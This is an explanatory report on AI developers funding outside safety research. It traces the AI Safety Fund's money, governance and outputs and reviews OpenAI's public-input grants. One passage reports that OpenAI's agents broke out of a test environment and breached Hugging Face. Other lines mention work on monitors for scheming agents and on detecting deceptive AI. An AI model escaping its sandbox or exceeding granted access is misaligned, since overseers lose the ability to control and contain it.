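# Developer-funded grants for external AI safety research

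## What developer-funded safety grants are and how to judge them

A developer-funded safety grant is money, computing time or model access that an AI developer gives to safety researchers it does not employ. "Developers" here means companies that build frontier models, the most capable of the day, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The recipients are university groups, nonprofits, small firms and independent researchers.

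AI safety research is work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and on finding out where they do not. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, company co-founder Wojciech Zaremba describes the core of the subject as whether models are "truthful, reliable, and aligned with human intent". Some researchers work on interpretability, which means explaining a model's answers from its internal workings. Others build evaluations, which are structured tests for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a pathogen, or do red teaming, where people act as attackers and try to make a system behave harmfully. Others study alignment, or how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intended.

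Developers do a good deal of safety research in-house. One reason to want others doing it too is that a company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest. Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, says of the labs in TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), "You don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." OpenAI gives a different reason in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* (February 2026). It says frontier labs are best placed for work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry. If today's dominant methods stop working as models grow, it will matter that researchers elsewhere were pursuing ideas that did not depend on them, in fields as different as cryptography and cognitive science.

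Outside researchers lack money, computing power and access to models. Any funder with enough money can supply the first two. But only the company that owns a closed model can give researchers access to more than a paying customer gets, such as its internals or a version without the usual safeguards. This is why researchers who would rather take a charity's money still end up dealing with developers.

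### The White House commitments of July 2023

OpenAI opened two small grant calls of its own in the spring of 2023. The first joint pledge by several developers came on July 21 of that year, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists the companies as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection.

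Three of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concern research. In the commitment on red teaming, the companies also promise to advance "ongoing research in AI safety", including interpretability and robustness against misuse. In another, they promise to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who find weaknesses and report them responsibly. The third covers research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy. The text doesn't specify amounts, recipients or deadlines, and a company could meet the promises on safety and societal-risk research entirely with its own staff. An Associated Press story in Claims Journal (2023) noted that the commitments call for some third-party oversight but don't specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

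Three months later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged money through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* described a pool of more than $10 million as "an important part of fulfilling" the commitment on outside discovery of flaws. Research grants fit that commitment only loosely, because they pay for work that may find nothing, whereas a bounty pays for a flaw that someone has found. The commitments also named no amount, so nobody can say whether $10 million meets them.

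### The forms that support takes

The simplest grants are cash. The developer publishes a call, researchers submit proposals, and the winners get money for salaries, equipment or study participants. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) is a typical call. It announces a program of up to $2 million, with proposals reviewed by the company's own team of experts.

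API credits are prepaid use of a developer's models through its programming interface. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes similar credits, worth up to $50,000, for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (further training) models. They are for safety studies of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Credits suit this work well because retraining a model is a direct way to test whether its safeguards survive tampering. However, credits can't cover salaries or living expenses, and they tie the study to the donor's product. Donors normally value them at list price, which probably exceeds what the computing costs them. Many awards combine cash and credits. Semafor reported in August 2026 that 14 policy projects would share $1 million in cash from OpenAI plus up to $1 million in credits. The total may be less than $2 million, because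 the credit figure is a maximum.

A fellowship supports a person for a fixed time. OpenAI (2026) announced one on April 6 that runs from September to the following February. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and OpenAI mentors, but no access to internal systems, and must produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end. Applicants had four weeks to apply. Short windows are normal for such placements, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which advises people to file an expression of interest when no applications are open.

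Paid evaluations are a borderline case. The developer hires an outside team to test a model or investigate an incident, so it is buying a service and it frames the question. The evaluator's own funding is also worth checking, because it may come mainly from elsewhere. OpenAI brought in researchers from two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. TNW reported that Redwood is funded by philanthropy, including a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving.

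Finally, a developer can give to a pooled fund, where several donors pay in and an administrator runs the calls for proposals, reviews and payments. The 2023 fund is one example. Another is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total of more than £27 million.

### From pledge to published result

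Money passes through four stages, and each leaves a different kind of document behind.

A pledge is a public statement that a sum will be given. It is documented in a press release, which is the easiest kind of document to find but the weakest evidence, because the money has not yet been given. Some announcements fall between a pledge and the next stage. In mid-2026 Zaremba wrote that the OpenAI Foundation was working to "finalize" more than $130 million in grants on AI resilience. At that point the foundation had announced a program and a total but had not publicly named any recipients.

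An award is the decision to give a stated sum to a named recipient, and the document to look for is a grantee list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients, their project titles and a combined total of more than $5 million. It does not give the amount for each project, so a reader cannot tell a large grant from a token one. A complete list would give the amount, start date and length of each grant.

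Disbursement, the money actually paid, is the hardest stage to see from outside. Funders often pay large grants in instalments, so the amount awarded can far exceed the amount paid so far. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months of 2026 and had paid out several hundred million of it by December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report.

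Annual reports and tax filings can help trace grant payments. An annual report may include accounts, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) does in its financial section, but an organization's overall accounts are of little use for tracing one fund unless they report it separately. Most US nonprofits must also file a yearly public tax return, Form 990, which lists grants above $5,000 to domestic organizations. This information is slow to emerge. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025, which listed about $41 million in awards to over 200 organizations, reached the press only in December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which cites The New York Times. The grants listed may also differ from the cash paid that year, since many nonprofits record a grant when they promise it. A company that gives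 from its own budget files no such return, so the only public record of payments from a program run inside a developer may be in the recipients' accounts.

The last stage is a published result, usually a paper, benchmark or dataset whose acknowledgements name the funder. One example from the 2023 fund, mentioned in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, is the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that tests whether models could help someone do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. An acknowledgement is good evidence that a project received some support, but almost no evidence of how much. A missing paper proves less than it seems to, because projects fail and some biosecurity results are better kept private.

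Manifund's *Trace*, a searchable database of AI safety grants, saves some of this work. It draws on public sources, so it doesn't include undisclosed grants.

### Four questions to ask of any program

1. How much did the donor announce?
2. How much reached the recipients?
3. Who chose the recipients?
4. Could the donor affect the choice or the findings?

Announced sums can overstate how much developers gave. "Up to" marks a maximum, and "more than" often describes a total from several donors. For example, the headline on the 2023 pledge names four companies, but the $10 million also includes gifts from four philanthropic donors. The announcement does not break down the total, so the developers' share is unknown.

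Funds differ in who chooses the grant recipients, and this can change during a fund's life. OpenAI's own team picked the winners of its mental health call. For the Alignment Project, OpenAI contributed money to a government institute's existing selection process. The 2023 pool initially fell between these two arrangements, with an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, and an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies. In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described Meridian as the fund's independent administrator. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and since then the association of donor companies has managed the money itself, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

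The question about influence is whether a donor could interfere, not whether it did, because actual interference rarely leaves a public trace, while a fund's rules show the opportunity for it. OpenAI wrote that its gift to the Alignment Project would not influence the existing selection process. In November 2026 it pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the network's research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings too. These are the right promises to make, but they are still the donor's own account. The grant agreement would settle the matter, but the public seldom sees it.

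### What each side wants from the arrangement

Developers get knowledge they can use. The 2023 fund went mainly to new evaluations and red-teaming techniques, which its donors need for their own models, and the White House text describes robust red teaming as essential for "building successful products". Developers can also assess possible recruits. OpenAI's fellowship aims to "develop the next generation of talent", and a company will learn more about someone from five months of mentoring than from an interview.

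Grants can also earn a developer goodwill, and this draws the sharpest criticism. TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that OpenAI publicized the fellowship hours after The New Yorker reported, in an investigation into its safety record, that the company had dissolved two internal safety teams and dropped safety from the most significant activities on its tax filings. The timing is suggestive but not strong evidence of motive, since a program with a partner organization, a workspace and fixed dates probably took weeks to prepare. The article's more serious point is that paying outsiders to study safety does not replace internal safety researchers, who had access that the fellows will not have.

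Researchers want resources they cannot easily get elsewhere, and demand far exceeds supply. OpenAI's mental health call drew more than 1,000 entries. Split equally, its full $2 million would have come to less than $2,000 per entry. The 11 grants of December 2025 came from over 100 proposals.

People on the other side fear dependence for two reasons. The familiar one is that people who live on a company's money go easy on the company. The other, which TNW raises, is that if AI wealth pays for the scrutiny of AI, a fall in AI share prices cuts the budget just when the case for scrutiny is strongest. Independent philanthropy is the obvious alternative, and Berger insists that Coefficient Giving, whose money comes overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But it may solve only part of the problem. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,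 suspects that the field's older donors are also heavily invested in AI. One commenter on Chen's questions was less worried, reasoning that safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had crashed. That holds if a crash means that progress has stalled, but not if share prices fall while the models keep getting better.

### Main programs, 2023 to 2026

The sums are those announced, not those paid.

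| Announced | Program | Donor | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Democratic Inputs to AI | OpenAI | $1 million | Cash |
| June 2023 | Cybersecurity Grant Program | OpenAI | $1 million | Cash and credits |
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors | Over $10 million | Pooled fund |
| December 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Cash |
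| July 2024 | Third-party evaluations initiative | Anthropic | None stated | Funded evaluations |
| July 2025 | Alignment Project | Governments, charities and developers | £15 million at launch | Pooled fund |
| December 2025 | AI and mental health grants | OpenAI | Up to $2 million | Cash |
| February 2026 | Gift to the Alignment Project | OpenAI | $7.5 million | Gift to a pooled fund |
| April 2026 | Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | None stated | Stipend, computing, credits |
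| Mid-2026 | AI Resilience program | OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million, not yet final | Cash |
| August 2026 | Tinker safety research grants | Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 per grant | Credits |
| November 2026 | Research network on AI and children | OpenAI | $2 million | Cash |

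## Tracing a pledge to payment: the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has existed long enough, and left enough documents, for an outsider to trace much of its money. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) launched it on October 25, 2023, according to a Meridian Institute notice reproduced on Granted AI, a grant-listing site. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI funded it alongside four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

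The Frontier Model Forum announced a single total of over $10 million for all eight funders. It planned to issue a call for proposals within the next few months and award grants shortly after.

### What each donor gave

Three of the eight gifts appear in other records, each for $1 million. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023) lists $1 million to the Meridian Institute for the fund. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile based on US nonprofit tax data, shows $1 million marked for the fund from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The third gift came from OpenAI's nonprofit, and AllMind AI's news digest *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring* describes it as the nonprofit's largest grant that year. OpenAI's 2024 tax return puts the nonprofit's total grants at about $7.6 million,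 so roughly 13% went to the fund.

If those three donors gave nothing more, the other five supplied about $9 million of what the FMF now calls a $12 million fund, or $1.8 million each on average. At least $2 million came from philanthropy, so the four companies did not supply the whole fund. They gave at most $10 million, but the only publicly documented developer contribution is OpenAI's $1 million, which leaves a range too wide to be of much use.

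The main risk in this kind of search is missing a payment because it is recorded under a different name. Schmidt appears under his own name in the 2023 announcement, as Schmidt Sciences in later ones, and as a third body in the tax data. The recipient also varies. McGovern's list has the Meridian Institute, while the Schmidt money went to Meridian Prime, a separate charity in Dillon, Colorado, with its own tax number. Someone who looked up only the Institute's returns would miss the Schmidt money.

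Most of the pledged money probably arrived. Impala, a nonprofit database, gives Meridian Prime revenue of $13.1 million for the 2024 filing year, and Holdings' *Meridian Prime Inc* gives assets of $13.2 million. For the year to September 2023, the charity had filed only the postcard return that US tax rules reserve for very small organizations, so its revenue jumped after the pledge. Cause IQ also lists $1 million for general support from the grantmaker Founders Pledge, with no stated link to the fund. Subtracting that from the revenue leaves $12.1 million, very close to the fund's stated size.

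The match could still be a coincidence. Meridian Prime had other funders, including the Rockefeller Foundation, and accounting rules let a charity count a firm promise as revenue before the cash comes in. Payments to researchers may also have started slowly, since Impala puts the charity's operating budget for the year at about $1.9 million, less than half of what the fund awarded in its first round. The full return for that year would help a lot, because its schedule of grants should list the larger US recipients and the amounts they received.

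The FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, as republished by the nonprofit-filings site Siviq, shows $2.0 million in membership dues, no contributions and no grants paid. So the donors' money did not pass through the FMF that year.

### Adding up the awards

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report from the end of 2025 has the best figures. It describes a $12 million fund that awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in round one and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in round two. The fund may have grown from the earlier figure of "over $10 million", but no announcement explains an increase, and the earlier figure could already have meant $12 million.

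| | Awards | Sum | Average award | Share of $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one, 2024 | 12 | $4.0 million | $333,000 | 33% |
| Round two, 2025 | 11 | $5.2 million | $473,000 | 43% |
| Both rounds | 23 | $9.2 million | $400,000 | 77% |
| In neither round | | $2.8 million | | 23% |

In the letter at the front of the same report, the executive director writes that the FMF "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. That is at least $800,000 more than the two rounds add up to.

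Several things could explain the gap. Meridian presumably charged for running the fund, and a 7% fee on $12 million would be $840,000. But the letter describes the money as research funding, which would not include a fee. The fund may also have made grants outside the two rounds. The FMF was also paying for a laboratory trial with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, and it gave the fund's email address for questions about the trial, though it did not name the fund as a payer. Or the letter may use "allocated" loosely to mean money set aside but not yet promised to anyone. The annual report doesn't say which explanation is right, so $9.2 million is the figure to quote for awards.

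The report's financial page doesn't help with this because it has no line for the fund. It gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025, and the percentages of spending that went to programs, administration and development. The fund's $12 million is plainly not included in these accounts, since it is more than double the FMF's combined revenue for the two years.

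None of these documents gives the amount paid. Round-two projects can last up to a year, so if the FMF pays in instalments, some of the $5.2 million may not have been paid until late 2026.

### How long it took

| Date | Months after the pledge | Event |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 0 | Pledge |
| April 2024 | 6 | Round one announced, without names |
| November 2024 | 13 | Biosecurity and cybersecurity calls open |
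| January 2025 | 15 | Proposals due |
| May 2025 | 19 | Meridian announces that it is closing |
| November 2025 | 25 | Round two awarded |
| December 2025 | 26 | Round-two names published |

The fund made its first grants six months after the pledge, which is quick for a new fund with eight donors, but it did so by skipping the call for proposals that the FMF had promised. Researchers who read the October 2023 announcement had to wait 13 months for a call, and those who then applied waited another 10 months after the deadline for a decision. These are long delays when the models under study change several times a year, and a team that had budgeted for particular staff may well have lost them.

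In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's page on the fund listed two rounds of grants and no news later than December 11, 2025. The remaining money was still intended for "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks", a phrase the FMF had also used in December 2025.

### Who chose the recipients

The first round had no open competition. In its April 2024 announcement, the Frontier Model Forum described the recipients as "solicited grantees", meaning the fund had approached them. Everyone else could fill in a form to register interest. This was a reasonable way to start, because few groups could build a serious test for biological risk in early 2024 and an administrator could contact them directly. The drawback is that the choice of grantees depends on whom the administrator already knows.

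The second round was competitive. Meridian Prime's request for proposals on cybersecurity, *RFP* (2024), opened on November 18, 2024 and closed nine weeks later. A matching call covered biosecurity, and the fund also invited proposals on AI agents and synthetic content. For biosecurity and cybersecurity combined, Meridian Prime planned 8 to 10 grants of $350,000 to $600,000 each, for projects of a year or less. That implies a total budget of $2.8 million to $6 million for the two subjects.

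The call listed the selection criteria but not their weights. Reviewers were to judge a project's likely impact, feasibility, relevance to frontier models, research ethics, plan for peer review and contribution to diversity in the field, as well as the team's qualifications and how openly it would share the product. A track record counted, but Meridian was willing to consider newcomers with a well-scoped project, especially if they had named advisers. Applicants could read the conflict-of-interest policy and the grant agreement before applying.

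The fund chose 11 of more than 100 proposals, or less than 11%. The Frontier Model Forum's list of winners includes universities (Caltech, Illinois, Morgan State and Toronto), nonprofits such as FAR.AI, and companies such as Faculty AI. Two of the 11, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had also received money in the first round, so the fund's 23 awards went to at most 21 organizations. None of the 11 project titles mentions synthetic content, although the annual report lists it among the risks the round addressed. Perhaps one of the broader projects covers it, or no proposal on the subject was good enough.

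The public record is weakest on the advisory committee. According to the 2023 announcement, the committee would include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience, but neither that announcement nor later ones named any members. In April 2024 the fund gave the committee a role in deciding how to share results, but it is not clear whether the committee also scored proposals. The running footer of the November 2024 calls seems to be left over from draft terms of reference, dated May 2024, for some kind of technical review. If so, the fund was still writing the rules for its reviewers a month after it announced its first grants.

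Because the committee's members aren't named, outsiders can't check them for conflicts of interest. It is reasonable to include company experts, since they know which tests already exist and which are now too easy for their models. But a panel with one company employee out of nine members is very different from a panel with five, and the public description is consistent with both.

### The deployed-models rule

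In round one, the fund paid only for research on versions of frontier models that developers had already released. The cybersecurity call in round two repeated this rule and linked to the Frontier Model Forum's definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

There are good practical reasons for the rule. Anyone can buy access to a deployed model, so a grantee can start work without a donor's permission, and other researchers can repeat the test. The fund also doesn't have to negotiate access with four companies.

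However, the rule kept grantees from studying models before release, when a bad result could still delay a launch or change the safeguards. It also excluded models that a developer uses only in-house. Studies of these models would put the most pressure on the donors. The documents don't show whether anyone excluded them for that reason, and the practical reasons are enough to explain the rule.

The rule also had an exception in Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) for biosecurity, which allowed work on applications of frontier models and on biodesign tools, the specialized software scientists use to design proteins and other biological parts. It invited proposals on removing dangerous knowledge from a model and on open-weight models whose safeguards survive tampering. Researchers could do much of this work without the donors' help.

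### The handover to the donors' trade association

On May 12, 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was winding down after 28 years. It was a nonprofit consultancy that worked mostly on subjects like climate, food systems and public health, and it blamed a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding climate for US nonprofits. It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish by the end of September. (The FMF dates the announcement to June.)

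The statement does not mention the AI Safety Fund or suggest that the fund was in trouble. The fund still had up to $8 million to award when it lost its administrator, which had run out of money for reasons unrelated to the fund. Donors usually check whether an administrator is competent and independent. This case suggests they should also review its accounts and name a backup administrator in the agreement.

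The fund then moved to the FMF. A mirror copy of the fund's website preserves the notice announcing the move. In it, the fund presented the FMF's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities as advantages. Lower down, the same page still described the fund as independently administered by Meridian. By June 13, the FMF was taking questions about the fund at an address on its own domain.

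The notice is probably right that people who work with developers every week know sooner which tests are missing. But the handover changed who controlled the decisions, not whether that knowledge was available. The original design already supplied it through the company experts on the advisory committee and a partnership in which Meridian could draw on FMF members' expertise.

Under the old arrangement, the donors' money went to Meridian Prime, a 501(c)(3) organization, the US tax category for charities. Meridian Prime had to use its assets for charitable purposes and did not answer to the companies. The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which exist to promote their members' common business interests. It describes its work as a public benefit and says it does not lobby, but member companies pay for it through fees and a board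 of their representatives oversees it. According to its tax return, each voting member company appoints one director.

The annual report lists six directors:

| Director | Employer | Role there |
|---|---|---|
| Nicole Foster | Amazon Web Services | Director, Global AI/ML |
| Michael Sellitto | Anthropic | Head of Global Affairs |
| Owen Larter | Google DeepMind | Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs |
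| Polina Zvyagina | Meta | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Natasha Crampton | Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| Sasha Baker | OpenAI | Head of National Security Policy |

Most of these are policy and public affairs jobs. Amazon and Meta employees sit on the board of the body that now runs the fund, although neither company is among the fund's announced donors. The four philanthropic donors have no board seats. Before the handover, no donor's employee was in charge of the body that held the money.

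The FMF's tax return for the year to June 2024 lists four of its five voting directors as "independent", which is misleading. On Form 990, the term means roughly that a director takes no pay from the organization and has no reportable dealings with it, so a full-time employee of Anthropic or Microsoft can easily qualify. The return also shows that the FMF's accounts for that year had no independent audit, which is common for a small new body but more of a concern for one that would soon manage several million dollars of other people's money.

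The handover may have had little effect on round two. Meridian had set the topics and criteria for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and had collected the proposals, well before then. Both of its calls stated that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not disqualify a proposal. Some of the winning projects could also produce awkward results for the donors, and a board intent on protecting its members would probably have chosen less sensitive work. FAR.AI, for example, is measuring what it calls the safety-adversary gap in language models, and Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme.

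The public record doesn't show who chose the winners. Applicants sent their proposals to Meridian, an independent charity, but received their answers from the FMF, the donors' trade association. The deadline for proposals was about four months before Meridian's announcement, which may or may not have been enough time to pick the winners. The annual report says that the FMF awarded the grants, and the December announcement mentions only a "rigorous review process".

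The handover matters more for the remaining money, up to $2.8 million, because the FMF can choose both the topics and the recipients. There is no open call, and the only published criterion is "urgent bottlenecks".

### What the grants produced

The best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, from round one. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, built it to see whether an AI model can help someone troubleshoot a failed virus experiment. Troubleshooting questions measure danger better than textbook questions do, because a novice can look up a protocol but usually gets stuck when it fails.

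The test has 322 questions on dual-use methods, those that serve both medicine and weapons. Many questions depend on images, and SecureBio used original micrographs and photographs, so a model that has only memorized published papers should do less well. Experts validated the questions. SecureBio restricts the dataset to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, which limits misuse and makes it harder for the answers to leak into training data.

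SecureBio published the test in April 2025. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The results showed that troubleshooting knowledge was no longer limited to specialists, though not that a novice with o3 could do the laboratory work, because the test doesn't measure practical skill. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported results on SecureBio's virology questions in the safety documents for their models.

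So the fund paid for work that its donors needed and that gave them unwelcome news, which counts in its favor. It is harder to say how much credit the fund deserves, because the FMF has not published the size of SecureBio's grant. The average grant in that round was $333,000.

The FMF's other example is the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, from the small firm Nemesys Insights. The firm broke the path to a bacterial weapon into steps and wrote about 1,000 prompts to match, so that a developer can see at which step a model gives the most help and put safeguards there. In June 2025 the FMF described the dataset and papers as forthcoming, pending a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The annual report used the same words half a year later, but the FMF may just have copied the paragraph, so this is only weak evidence of a delay.

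These are two of 12 projects, and a fund naturally puts its best work in its annual report, so they tell us little about how the other ten went. Round one also paid for work on detecting deceptive behavior in AI systems, but the annual report describes no results from it. A one-year project in round two that began in November 2025 would run until November 2026, and papers usually appear some months later.

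### Repeating the exercise on another fund

The same steps work for most funds. They take perhaps a day or two if the fund is American, and longer elsewhere.

1. Save the announcement and write down every sum, donor, date and administrator in it. Web pages change. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described the fund as "administered independently by Meridian Prime", and the current one does not.
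2. Find the legal entity that holds the money, and its tax number. It may not be the organization in the headline.
3. Search from the donors' side. Foundations publish grant lists and file returns, and this is how the three $1 million gifts came to light.
4. Add up the awards yourself, and compare the sum with the pledge and with whatever total the fund now uses.
5. Check which year a tax return covers. The FMF's return for July 2023 to June 2024 carries the tax year 2023, while its annual report seems to call the same period fiscal 2024. The FMF filed that return in February 2025. On the same timetable, the one covering the November 2025 awards should appear in early 2027.
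6. Ask recipients what they received and when. The University of Illinois and Morgan State are public universities, so a public-records request may produce the grant agreement even if nobody answers an email.
7. Look for papers and datasets that acknowledge the fund, and allow at least a year after the award.

A pledge may have stalled if a promised date passes and no new date replaces it, or if successive documents repeat the same sentence about future plans. Other signs are that the fund has money left but no open call, or that its administrator changes and nobody says who will now choose the recipients. These signs are not proof that a pledge has stalled: in October 2025, the AI Safety Fund's deadline for proposals had passed nine months earlier and the fund had lost its administrator, but a month later it awarded more than $5.2 million.

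The round-two awards came 19 months after the announcement of round one. By August 2026, only nine months had passed since those awards, so the fund was not yet late by its own standards. It will be late if the last $2.8 million is still unspent in the summer of 2027.

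## Running a call inside the company: OpenAI's public-input and cybersecurity grants

The AI Safety Fund took 13 months to issue an open call. A developer that runs its own program can move much faster because it has no other donors to consult. OpenAI opened two programs in the spring of 2023, Democratic Inputs to AI and the Cybersecurity Grant Program, with $1 million for each. Both were much smaller than the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants program that followed in December. OpenAI wrote both calls, helped choose all the winners, and was the most likely user of the results.

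### The question behind Democratic Inputs

People disagree about how a chatbot should behave, such as whether it should give medical advice or send the user to a doctor. In *Democratic inputs to AI*, published on May 25, 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in letting the public set rules for chatbots, within the limits of the law. The money was to come from OpenAI's nonprofit.

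OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and then reaches a decision transparently. It cared more about improving the process than about the answers the process produced. Each team had to build a prototype, try it with at least 500 people, publish a report and release its code under an open-source license.

Teams could pick from eight policy questions or write their own. OpenAI's list included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes, whether it should offer emotional support, and how it should describe public figures. All eight were about model behavior so that OpenAI could run A/B tests comparing versions of a model that follow different policies. This focus was sensible, but it kept the program away from larger questions, such as who should share in the profits from AI. OpenAI acknowledged that a democratic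 process could address those too.

Reviewers were to consider eight factors, for which OpenAI published no weights. They were to assess how a team would measure the quality of its process, keep out trolls and fake accounts, include people with little experience of AI, protect minority opinions and moderate fairly. They were also to assess whether the process could scale up online and produce usable guidance, and whether people would understand and trust it.

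Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). A joint committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winners. OpenAI wrote that far more than ten teams were qualified, so the committee aimed for a range of backgrounds and methods. With a success rate of about 1%, applicants could learn very little from a rejection. If each application took three days, the applicants together spent about 12 working years applying for $1 million in grants.

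### What the teams built

The Case Law team, from the University of Washington, started from the weakness of general rules. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student on the team, gave an example in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk. A rule that tells a model to consider "both sides" of a political question is little help to a Canadian who wants to compare four parties. The team's remedy was a collection of specific cases, which it built for legal advice in three steps:

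1. It gathered 33 seed cases, some from a Reddit forum on legal advice and others written by an attorney on the team.
2. In online workshops, 20 legal experts looked at possible answers and wrote down what made an answer appropriate or not.
3. The team varied the seed cases along those dimensions to produce many more cases.

A developer can test a draft policy on such a collection, or use the cases and experts' judgments to train a model. But the experts were lawyers, legal scholars and law students, so this part of the method did not yet gather public input.

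Collective Dialogues looked for rules that opposing groups could both accept. The team had people discuss a policy, then calculated support for each statement overall and within each subgroup. Every guideline its US participants produced, even on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. But in each session, the majority outvoted a few people who felt it was wrong to restrict an assistant's answers at all. Measuring support by party can therefore miss a minority that is spread across parties.

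Democratic Fine-Tuning tried to identify the values underlying people's opinions. Its chatbot gave people a hard scenario, such as a girl from a religious family who is considering an abortion, and asked what mattered in responding to her. It turned their answers into "value cards", which participants then compared. The team combined the comparisons into a "moral graph" that a developer could use to fine-tune a model. In April 2024 the team was still trying to fine-tune a model with the graph and had not yet shown that doing so improved it.

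Another team, Inclusive.AI, tested voting rules. It gave participants tokens to spread over many statements so they could show how strongly they felt. Participants saw a method as more democratic if it captured strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say.

Many teams in the program found that people's opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single survey is a poor basis for a lasting rule. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that more optimistic people were more enthusiastic about how models behave. A developer that surveys only people who are easy to reach online will therefore probably overestimate how much the public approves of its models' behavior.

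### What OpenAI did with the results

In January 2024 OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for feeding public input into its models and to run pilots with the grantees' prototypes. That April, team member Teddy Lee said the team was working several of the prototypes into OpenAI's development process. He also described a plan to keep experts from setting the norms for mental health conversations just because they knew the subject. Experts would identify what matters in a case, members of the public would propose and vote on outcomes, and the experts would then draft the model's behavior.

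By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August it published a full study, *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared public preferences with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

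The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Model Spec than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and it noted that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the ranking model interpreted the Spec, so the model's rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. The disagreements also matter more than the average, since they fell on subjects where people most want a say.

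OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred some and declined others, and published examples of the adopted and declined changes. But it did not check the final proposals with the participants. The study also fell short of the company's 2023 definition of a democratic process, because participants ranked answers individually, without deliberating as a group, and OpenAI made the decisions.

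A ranking shows which answer people liked but not why, so a later release, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), included the criteria that participants had written or rated for each prompt. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for instance, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The researchers scored new answers against these criteria and asked 982 people to rank them. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's view better than an individual's. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version of the dataset often reflects the dominant views.

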